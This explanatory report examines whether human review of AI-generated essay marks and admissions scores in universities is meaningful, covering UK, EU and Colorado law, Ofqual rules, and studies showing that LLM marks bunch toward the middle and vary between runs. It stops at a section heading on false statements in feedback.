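# Human oversight of AI-generated feedback and admissions recommendations: when a review is real and when it is a tick-box

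## What the reviewer of an AI output is asked to do

Human oversight of AI in education means that a person checks what an AI system has produced about a student or applicant and can change it. Universities, colleges and exam bodies use these systems to draft feedback on written work, suggest marks, and score or rank applicants. They usually call the arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning that the AI output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. This describes the order of events, but not what the reviewer looks at, how long she has, or whether she could have reached a different result. A tick-box review is one that is recorded as done but could not, or did not, change the outcome. A careful review and a tick-box review can leave the same record of a name, a time and a click.

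In one invented case, a university lecturer has 80 essays to mark. For each essay, an AI tool shows her a proposed mark and 300 words of feedback addressed to the student, with a button labelled "release". She can open the essay, change the mark and rewrite the feedback, or just press the button. In a second invented case, an admissions adviser has six working hours to get through 120 files, or three minutes each. Her screen shows "reject, 41/100" and no reasons. She can open the applicant's file and enter a different outcome, and nothing is sent to the applicant until she confirms or changes the outcome shown. Both women are reviewing a recommendation, meaning an AI output that proposes an outcome for a person, such as a mark, a score, a rank or "reject".

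### Where the mark and the score come from

The marker's tool runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. The tool combines the essay, the marking rubric (the grid that sets out what earns which mark), an instruction to mark and comment, and sometimes a few essays that people have already marked into one input for the model. The model then produces a mark and a commentary. Ten UK universities have been trying out the marking platform Graide since autumn 2025 in a pilot run by Jisc, a non-profit that supports universities' digital infrastructure. According to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026), Graide works from rubrics and example essays, and an academic confirms the marks and feedback before students receive them.

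*AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* (Hall, 2026), a Chronicle of Higher Education report underwritten by the software vendor Watermark, describes a test by the historian Cameron Blevins. He ran three anonymised essays from 2019 and their rubric through a custom AI tool, and with some exceptions its grades and comments resembled his own. Three essays are too few to generalise from. It matters more for a reviewer that the tool's comments read like the reasons for its mark but may not be. Both are text generated from the same input, and 300 fluent words can accompany a mark that a careful reader of the essay would never give.

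The adviser's score, by contrast, comes from a model fitted to the university's past admissions decisions. Developers turn each earlier applicant's file into a row of numbers (grades, previous institution, features of the reference letters) and search for the weights that best reproduce those decisions. In the simplest version, the model adds up a new applicant's weighted numbers, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, and converts the sum into a probability of admission, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 41/100 would then stand for p = 0.41. If the model is well calibrated, about 41 in every 100 past applicants with that score were admitted. Applicants who score below a cut-off, which the adviser's screen also does not show, are marked "reject". Nothing on the screen would correct an adviser who misread 41/100 as a poor exam mark.

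The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using its own model of this type for graduate admissions in 2013 and abandoned it seven years later, amid criticism. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported that the model treated attendance at an "elite" university, or a reference letter containing the word "best", as predictive of admission. A score built this way measures how closely an applicant resembles the people a department used to admit, which is different from how well the applicant would do. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out to Higher Ed Dive that past decisions cannot fully show how well an applicant would do, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

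### How widely institutions use them

AI is now common in teachers' work but still fairly rare in marking. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which surveyed 18,114 academic staff as well as students across 35 countries, 77% of the staff said they use AI in their teaching, for anything from slides to administration. Watson and Rainie (2026), in *The AI Challenge*, asked specifically about grading, in a survey run by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University in October and November 2025. Of 1,057 US faculty, 11% used generative AI to grade student work, 2% a lot and 9% a little. The sample was not scientific, and most respondents considered it illegitimate for a lecturer to grade essays with AI, which may have made some users reluctant to admit doing so.

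British figures show a similar pattern, though the recent ones come from schools. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey, which polled members in English state schools in February 2026, found that 76% of teachers used AI for their work and 7% used it for marking. Among secondary teachers, the share using it for marking had risen from 6% to 10% in a year. For universities, Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) lists drafting feedback and checking it against grading criteria among staff uses of AI, but doesn't report how many staff do either.

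In admissions the numbers are smaller still. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of US four-year colleges by the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test. About 5% used AI to sort and process applicants and their materials, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them automatically, although 16% were considering automated scoring. These percentages are based on fewer than 280 answers, but they are a better guide than an earlier poll, *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*, in which half of the respondents from higher education said that their institution used AI in admissions. That poll counted any use in the process, which would include chatbots, and a third of the College Board's respondents had one. The College Board asked about the 2024–25 cycle, however, and practice has changed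 since. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the institutions turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts.

### In the loop, monitoring, or absent

A simple way to classify the human role is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If students receive no marks until the marker acts, she is in the loop. If the tool releases every mark at midnight unless she objects, she is monitoring, an arrangement often called "human on the loop", and her silence counts as consent. If outputs take effect with nobody watching, the system is fully automated.

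Colleges admitted some applicants without individual judgement before the current tools existed. Bloem and colleagues found that 35% of the colleges used automatic or guaranteed admission for at least some applicants, which means that anyone who meets criteria set by the state or the university system receives an offer. Applicants who know these fixed criteria can check whether they meet them, which they cannot do with a fitted score.

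Real systems also mix the roles. The chief technology officer of Student Select, which sells admissions software, told Higher Ed Dive that the software sorts applicants into three tiers by their likelihood of admission. Officers can approve the top tier quickly, and staff still review the others. The label "human in the loop" is accurate, because a person acts on every file before a decision goes out. But by then the sorting has already determined who hears early and how much attention each file gets, and by this description no person approves each applicant's tier.

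The label is a weak guarantee because it doesn't specify what the person in the loop does. The University of Texas could truthfully say that its model never decided alone, since at least one faculty member looked over the recommendations. The adviser's employer could say the same about her. Whether such a look amounts to "meaningful human involvement", the test in UK law, is a separate question.

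### The steps of a review and the conditions for it

A full review has five steps. The reviewer looks at the essay or application file itself, not the AI's account of it. She forms a view, compares it with the AI's output, and changes the output if the comparison calls for it. Finally, she answers for the result, which means she can give her own reasons for it to the student, an external examiner or an appeal panel.

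A reviewer may do all of this and reasonably leave the output unchanged. But if she skips reading the evidence and forming her own view, she has nothing to compare the output with. She can only judge whether it looks plausible, which well-written feedback nearly always does. Both invented screens encourage this because they show her the output before she has read anything, and seeing a number first tends to pull a reviewer's judgement towards it (anchoring).

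Each step depends on something the institution can supply or withhold. To look at the evidence and compare it with the output, the reviewer needs information about the person's work and about what the output is based on. Reading and forming a view require time and competence, both in the subject and, to some degree, in the tool. Changing the output requires authority. The reviewer also needs freedom to disagree without penalty, which is easy to confuse with authority. A reviewer may have the power to overrule the output but good reason never to use it, for instance if her manager treats every change as a delay. If any one of these five conditions is missing, the review fails at a particular step. For example, an expert with the whole file and enough time can only comment on the output if she has no power to change it, and a reviewer with full power but no information can only guess whether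 the output is right.

| Condition | The marker | The adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present: she has the essay, the rubric and the proposed feedback | Missing: she has the file, but no reasons, no cut-off and no list of what the model counted |
| Time | Doubtful: nobody limits her per essay, but the tool is there to save time | Missing: three minutes per file |
| Competence | Present in her subject, untested for the tool | Present for reading applications, missing for reading the score |
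| Authority | Present | Present on paper |
| Freedom to disagree | Present, though disagreeing costs more work than agreeing | Missing in practice: the timetable penalises it |

Of the two reviewers, the marker is much better placed. She could do a proper review now if she chose to, but the tool was bought to save time, and that is mainly what stands in her way. The feedback on 80 essays runs to 24,000 words, and if she also reads every essay and forms her own view, much of the promised saving disappears. Tom Moule, a senior AI specialist at Jisc, told Times Higher Education that this tension is one of the greatest challenges of bringing AI into assessment, since more oversight reduces the time saved. Disagreeing with the tool also takes more work than agreeing, because she can release a mark with one click but has to rewrite the feedback to match if she changes it.

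The harm a cursory review can do depends partly on whether the essay is formative, meaning it is assessed to help the student improve, or summative, meaning its mark counts. Poor comments on a first draft may waste a revision, but the student can query them and her tutor can correct them before anything goes on her record. A wrong summative mark goes into her result. Moule, who organised the British pilot, considered AI better suited to frequent formative feedback and thought a role in summative assessment "a long way off". The marker is already using AI for summative assessment, since her 80 essays count towards students' results.

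Competence is harder to judge from outside. In the Digital Education Council survey, 36% of academic staff said that they systematically evaluate AI output against criteria such as accuracy and bias, and a further 12% placed themselves above that level. Another 47% said only that they understand that output may be wrong and needs checking. These are self-ratings, which tend to be generous. Watson and Rainie found that 68% of their respondents thought their institution had not prepared staff to use generative AI for teaching and mentoring. For admissions staff, Stoyanovich argued in Higher Ed Dive that a reviewer needs some background in how a tool works before deciding whether to accept or contest its recommendation. The adviser may be excellent at reading a personal statement and still not know what the figure 41 measures.

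Her main problem, however, is time. At Kenyon College in Ohio, two people read each file, one for the academic record and one for activities and recommendations. Kenyon receives about 8,500 applications a year and used no AI in its review at the time of USC Rossier's *Balancing the potentials and pitfalls of AI in college admissions*. The adviser has three minutes per file to do both jobs and check a score. Suppose ten of the 120 recommendations seem odd to her and she spends 15 minutes on each of those files. That takes 150 of her 360 minutes and leaves 210 for the other 110 applicants, or less than two minutes each. She is allowed to overrule the score, but finding out whether she should takes time away from other applications.

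## When the law treats a person as having taken the decision

The adviser can overrule the score, and applicants hear nothing until she acts. In the United Kingdom, a test that Parliament rewrote in 2025 determines whether a rejection then counts in law as her decision. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

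The new articles apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, works through these three steps in the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), part of its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. ADM stands for automated decision-making.

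A university that fails to involve a person meaningfully has not necessarily broken the law. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from a few exceptions. Institutions may now make such decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include telling the person about the decision and letting them contest it. Article 22B keeps part of the ban, which matters for admissions. It restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These decisions require either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority.

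Application files often contain such information. An applicant may mention an illness to explain a poor year, or a disability to explain a gap. If the adviser's score draws on that information, Article 22B doesn't apply as long as her review is meaningful. If her review is nominal, the university may have taken an unlawful decision, even though its records show that a human was involved.

### Decisions and significant effects

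The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. The system must evaluate personal information in some way. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and the machine only applies it, the decision is that person's. The ICO gives the example of a business choosing which payment cards to accept. By this reasoning, if a British university guaranteed admission to everyone above a published grade, as many American colleges do, that would probably count as a human decision.

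The adviser's score does not fit that description, because a model compared the applicant's record with past admissions and nobody chose a rule that would reject her. This is closer to another of the ICO's examples, a lettings platform that analyses someone's letting history and ratings from previous landlords and then allows or prevents a lease. The tool also evaluates personal information when it marks an essay. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings still bound British courts at the time, held that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data.

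A decision is significant if it has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. The ICO's list of areas to consider includes access to education and relevant opportunities, with "awarding grades, personalised learning" as its examples. The ICO says only that decisions in these areas *may* have a significant effect, so a decision isn't significant just because it concerns education. Rejecting a university application would surely qualify.

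The significance of a mark is harder to judge. Two marks too few on an essay that counts for a tenth of a module will make no difference to most students, but could lower the degree class of someone on a boundary. When decisions taken at scale affect some people much more than others, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the two groups. The marker with 80 essays can't do that, since she doesn't know how the students' other marks will turn out. Her university would be wise to treat every summative mark as significant.

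### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22A makes a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and leaves "meaningful" undefined. The Secretary of State has power to make regulations on which cases qualify. In its draft, the ICO gives five criteria and describes them as non-exhaustive. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
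- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

She should do so for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. This matters to universities because they are used to checking marking by sampling. When a moderator samples 10 of 80 essays marked by a colleague, the colleague has read the other 70. If an AI tool did the marking, nobody has read those 70, however carefully the moderator checks the 10.

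A review also counts only if the person acts before the institution applies the decision and while she can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. That is too late, so an appeal route can't replace a first review. Designing the system or merely entering the data doesn't count as involvement either. Under the draft, a lecturer doesn't take part in any particular marking decision just by writing the rubric and choosing the sample essays, even though those choices shape every mark.

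In the ICO's example of involvement that does count, an HR manager warns an employee about lateness after an automated clocking-in system flags her. He reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to issue the warning, and he needs no statistical training to see from it whether she arrived late. Someone reviewing a fitted admissions score has nothing comparable to read.

Article 22A(2) requires anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to predict their performance or behaviour. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. A person can still be meaningfully involved when profiling is used, but if the decision rests mostly on a profile, the institution will find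 it harder to show that the person made a real contribution. The adviser's score, which predicts an outcome from grades, previous institution and reference letters, is profiling on any ordinary reading. An AI mark for a single essay is a less clear case, because the tool evaluates a piece of work rather than predicting something about its author.

The ICO's criteria do not say that a reviewer needs enough time and the freedom to disagree without penalty. The need for time is arguably implied, because a reviewer has to read the relevant data to take it into account. The freedom to disagree is less clearly implied, and a manager who criticised reviewers for every change they made could still claim to meet the criteria as written.

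The guidance still seems to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, published on Mondaq, that the ICO had promised a final version for the summer. But on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. Arnold & Porter doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027.

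Universities have little reason to wait for either, because regulators set out the main requirement years ago. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the same view from the ICO, that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

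It is unclear how many organisations meet this standard. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover all sectors, and much of the AI involved makes no decisions about people. The ICO also observes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making (ADM), and infers that true ADM is uncommon because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference seems too generous, because the legal test requires more than *some* involvement. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, the ICO found in its own work on recruitment that the human review employers claimed was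 often inconsistent or superficial.

### The two reviewers under the UK test

The adviser's case easily passes the first two steps because a system evaluated the applicant and a rejection affects the applicant's access to education. On the third step, the university can point out that the adviser acts before the applicant hears anything and has authority to enter a different outcome. But the adviser doesn't know which factors produced the score of 41, nobody has trained her in how the model works, and the score is a profile. If she confirms "reject" without opening the file, the decision is very probably solely automated, regardless of her job description.

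Suppose instead that she opens the file and reads for most of her three minutes. The university could then argue that she decided on the application herself, as admissions staff always have, and that the score was just one of the things she considered. On that view she wouldn't need to understand the model, just as she doesn't need to know how a referee chose his words. I would give this argument weight if she had formed her own view first, or if she sometimes reached a different result and could explain why. It is much weaker if the first thing she sees is "reject" and a second look would put her behind schedule. The ICO asks for involvement that is active and has a real influence on the result, and three minutes spent looking for something to contradict the score may not meet either requirement.

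The marker is in a better position but could still fail the ICO's criteria. Two of them require her to review the decision and take the relevant data into account, so having the expertise and the power to change the mark is not enough. If she presses "release" without reading the essay, she has not considered the evidence behind the mark, and the decision is solely automated even though a qualified person approved it. The criteria apply to each student separately, so the legal status can differ within one batch. She may have taken the decision on the 50 essays she read in the morning but not on the 30 she released unread before going home, and the platform would log all 80 approvals identically.

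Agreement with the tool is not evidence that a marker did or didn't take the decision herself. If she reads and judges 80 essays and keeps every mark the tool proposed, she has taken 80 decisions.

### Why formative feedback often falls outside

If the 80 essays were first drafts that carried no mark, the result would usually be different. Comments on a draft don't admit anyone, fail anyone or change a degree result. A lawyer could argue that the feedback was not a decision, or was one without a significant effect, and in either case Articles 22A to 22D would not apply. The student would then have no right under Article 22C to contest the feedback, even if no person had looked at it.

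A student may still learn less because of an AI tool's feedback. She might cut a sound argument because the feedback wrongly called it confused, or build her final essay on a paragraph that was rated highly but misreads the source. The same mistake may recur for everyone on the course, in the feedback on every draft. The student rarely has a specific event to challenge, because the lower mark comes later and seems to reflect her own work. The legal test requires a decision with serious consequences for an individual, and a term of poor teaching seldom amounts to one.

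The ICO's mention of "personalised learning" suggests, however, that software could be taking significant decisions if it uses a student's drafts to choose her exercises or to place her in a lower track. The rest of data protection law covers her essay whether or not Article 22A does.

### Ofqual and the human assessor

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has a stricter rule for the qualifications it oversees. It supervises some 240 awarding organisations, which issue about 11 million certificates a year, including GCSEs and A-levels. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). Safeguards can make a solely automated decision compliant under Article 22C, but they would not make marking by AI alone compliant with Ofqual's rule, however little the mark matters.

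The rule follows from how Ofqual defines an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from an awarding organisation to its centres, quotes the definition: "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking." That person applies criteria to judge what level the learner has reached. Software isn't a person, so work that only software has marked has had no assessor. Because the definition also covers the review of marking, someone who approves an AI mark without comparing the work with the criteria has arguably not assessed the work either. Ofqual has not put it in those terms, but it would be odd if approval without that comparison could satisfy a requirement for human judgement.

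Besides its argument about wording, Ofqual took the precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair to students. It accepts computer-based marking where human experts have clearly set the marking scheme and the system cannot depart from it, much as the ICO attributes a pre-set rule to the person who set it. Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, also warned in a 2026 speech that AI can go beyond the rules people gave it, especially in cases that nobody anticipated (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

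Ofqual has kept to this position so far. In a working paper of 14 January 2026, Ofqual (2026) repeated that using AI as the sole mechanism for determining a mark breaks its regulations, but invited discussion of other uses. When it updated the 2024 policy on 16 July 2026, it described its regulatory approach as unchanged, in a notice that BATOD reproduces in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

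A rule against using AI as the "sole" marker leaves unclear how much a teacher may rely on it. Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, allows teachers to use chatbots to help mark coursework. After critics attacked the guidance, a spokesperson said that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, according to HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking*. Adding "primary" partly addresses the problem, because a teacher who glances at the chatbot's mark and copies it down has presumably let the chatbot do most of the marking. But the wording doesn't specify how much of their own judgement teachers must use. None of this binds university lecturers, since Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees.

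### Scores and reviewers under EU data protection law

The EU kept the older model. Article 22 of its GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the Working Party read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A decision that gets only a tick-box review can therefore be unlawful in the EU, while in Britain it might only trigger safeguards.

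The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain the score.

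In admissions, this means that if an outside company scored applicants and a European university almost always followed its scores, the company might already have taken an automated decision when it produced a score, before any adviser opened the file. The adviser's own university built its model in-house, whereas SCHUFA concerned a score passed between organisations. The court's reasoning could extend to a score passed between two offices of one university, but the court did not rule on that. In the UK the ruling is persuasive at most, because it came after the country had left the EU.

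The largest recent penalty under Article 22 leaves largely untested how little a reviewer can do before a European regulator disregards the review, because the case involved no reviewer, even a nominal one. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions*, from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the Dutch authority's view that any human review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome, which matches the ICO's position.

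### The AI Act's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems first by their purpose. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which in education include determining access or admission to institutions at all levels and evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Both invented tools would be on the list in the EU, and adding a human reviewer wouldn't by itself take them off it. The phrase about steering may also cover some formative tools that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

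Article 6(3) provides a way out for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, among other things because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The system must do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting transcripts from different countries into one format;
- improve the result of a completed human activity, such as correcting the grammar in feedback that a lecturer has written;
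- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a marker who has become harsher over the week, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment, such as sorting documents into the right files.

Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception for preparatory work cannot apply to it. The adviser's model evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling. Its developer therefore could not rely on the exception by arguing that the adviser still has to act on the score, however careful she was. The argument for exempting the marker's tool is slightly stronger on profiling, but the tool proposes the mark itself, which is hard to describe as preparation for marking.

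Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would be hard to argue that a screen showing only "reject, 41/100" lets a reviewer interpret the output correctly. The awareness requirement is modest, though, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

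None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a European applicant with an unexplained score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Colorado's different trigger

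Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205), as passed, coverage did not depend on the reviewer. The Act covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a *substantial factor* in one, including decisions about education enrolment and educational opportunities. An AI output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The adviser's score would meet that description even if she read every file carefully, so a college could not avoid the Act by adding a human reviewer.

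In 2025, legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and they may have changed it again since, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what a Colorado college must do now. The Act's approach still has a practical advantage over the British and European tests for automated decisions, because an applicant would not have to find out what the adviser did in those three minutes to know whether the law covered her.

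## The errors a reviewer has to catch

The marker with 80 essays protects her students only if she can find the outputs that are wrong. A proposed mark may be too high or too low, and it might have come out differently on a second run. The feedback may include a false statement about the essay, advice that would suit any essay, or a comment that contradicts the mark. She can spot some of these errors on the screen, but the most damaging ones are visible only to someone who has read the essay. (The adviser's score can be wrong too, but it comes with no comments that she could test.)

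### Marks that bunch in the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), a Cambridge-led study, tested AI marking on 761 psychology essays that staff at three universities had already marked. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked the essays, using whichever of 27 prompts worked best for that model. The team then averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. British universities group marks into classes: a first (70 and above), an upper second or 2:1 (60–69), a lower second (50–59), a third (40–49) and a fail. The averaged AI mark fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

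Even these figures overstate how well the models mark, because so many essays get a 2:1. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's full results. In its test sample, 53% of the Cambridge essays and 36% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays had a human mark in the 60s, which is a 2:1. Giving every essay a 2:1 without reading it would have matched the human class at those same rates. The models matched it ten percentage points more often than that at Cambridge, but no more often at Manchester Metropolitan.

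The models did so poorly because they bunched their marks together. When human markers put two essays ten marks apart, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Essays with a human mark of 60 to 64 came out less than two marks too low, but those below 50 came out almost 12 marks too high, and firsts almost 12 too low. The researchers tried telling the models to avoid bunching and giving them the full marking rubric. Neither improved any of the models, and the rubric made Gemini's marks worse. Stretching the marks out afterwards restored their spread but raised the average error, because it also magnified each mistake.

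*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in another subject. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. In the simplest of four conditions, the model had only the essay and the rubric. In the other three, the researchers ran all the essays through one continuous chat, supplied human marks, or supplied human marks with the feedback.

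The AI gave weak and strong essays nearly the same mark. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. The averages don't show this bunching, because the AI means ranged from only 3.6 marks below the human mean of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. Overall marks for individual essays were up to 24 too low or 21 too high, and on the criterion for organisation the gap reached 40. Human marks and feedback helped a little, but inconsistently. The single continuous chat produced the strongest bunching and generally the highest marks, which is a concern for any lecturer who pastes a whole batch into one conversation.

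Some of the error comes from style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Together with the university, these features explained 38.5% of the variation in the averaged AI marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Both kinds of mark rose with length and a richer vocabulary. Complex sentences were associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable association with human ones. These correlations don't show how the models arrive at a mark, but they suggest that a reviewer should be most suspicious of the AI mark when a polished essay has little content or a good argument is written in plain prose.

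Bunching also makes wrong marks hard to see. If an essay deserves 75 and the tool proposes 63, the marker sees one more mark in the low 60s, with feedback that describes a decent 2:1. An absurd mark would be much easier to catch. Checking with another AI model helps little because all three OpRaise models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least.

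### How far human markers disagree

Two lecturers often disagree about a mark, so a gap between an AI mark and a human mark doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. OpRaise had only one official mark per essay, so it could not measure disagreement between lecturers directly. Corsi and colleagues cite older British studies, in which the correlation between two markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory psychology units and from 0.47 to 0.72 on exam answers. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on which essays are better, and 0 means none.

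A newer Durham University study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found far less agreement among five experienced markers, who marked scripts of five short physics essays each. Pairs of markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, and their rankings of the scripts were almost unrelated. The table compares these human figures with the OpRaise results, using for each university the single model that ranked its essays best.

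| Who is compared | Average gap in marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, compulsory psychology units | not given | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| Two humans, university exam answers | not given | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| Two humans, Durham physics essays | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| AI and human, Cambridge | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| AI and human, Nottingham | 5.9 | 0.46 |
| AI and human, Manchester Metropolitan | 8.3 | 0.43 |

At Cambridge the best model agreed with the official mark about as well as a second lecturer might. At the other two universities agreement was just below the range in the older studies, though well above the Durham figure. A university could fairly argue that students already live with this much uncertainty, but the tool's errors follow a different pattern. A harsh lecturer affects only the essays in her own pile, and a second marker may well be less harsh. A tool that bunches marks affects every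 strong essay in the cohort in the same way, and a second model will probably repeat the mistake.

The Durham results also show the risk of judging a tool by its average error. Without example essays, the AI marks were 9.6 to 25.1 marks away from the average of the five human markers, depending on the model. With marked examples added, the gap fell to between 3.0 and 5.9 for four of the five models, but the AI's ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models had learned which marks were typical, and the human markers agreed so little that a program giving every script 66 would also have come close to their average marks.

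AI marking works much better on questions with a definite answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave AI models the official solutions to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions and found that the models' marks had correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with human marks. These figures are probably optimistic, because the answers came from an older AI model, not from students. When the researchers supplied deliberately wrong solutions, the average error of the models' combined marks rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%, partly because correct answers no longer matched the key. For such questions, a reviewer should check the answer key before checking any student's mark.

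### Results that change on a second run

A reviewer normally sees one mark per essay and cannot tell whether the tool would produce it again. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 essays five times. Depending on the model, 1% to 13% of the essays changed degree class. Kay and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 15 essays repeatedly. The typical spread (standard deviation) of the overall mark was 1.5 marks for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1, and on single criteria it was up to about 5. A difference of two marks matters mainly near a class boundary.

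A reviewer can see this kind of error only by running the tool again, which requires no knowledge of the essay. But matching marks are little evidence that the mark is right. The models in both studies were fairly consistent, yet they consistently marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have already replaced all of these. Kay and colleagues note that ChatGPT 5.5 was current by the time they submitted their article. The autumn publications don't test the newer models either. The October paper analyses the OpRaise marks from March 2026 in more depth, and the study that Yeadon and colleagues revised in September covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models of that generation.

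Bunching appeared in every model that OpRaise and Kay's team tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so a university shouldn't assume that an upgrade has fixed it, though later models may well mark better. It also can't rely on another university's test, because accuracy varied between universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers first suspected that this was because the universities' grades were spread differently. In their later analysis, the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge essays were all written in exams and the Manchester Metropolitan ones were all coursework, but the study could not isolate the cause.

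### False statements in the feedback

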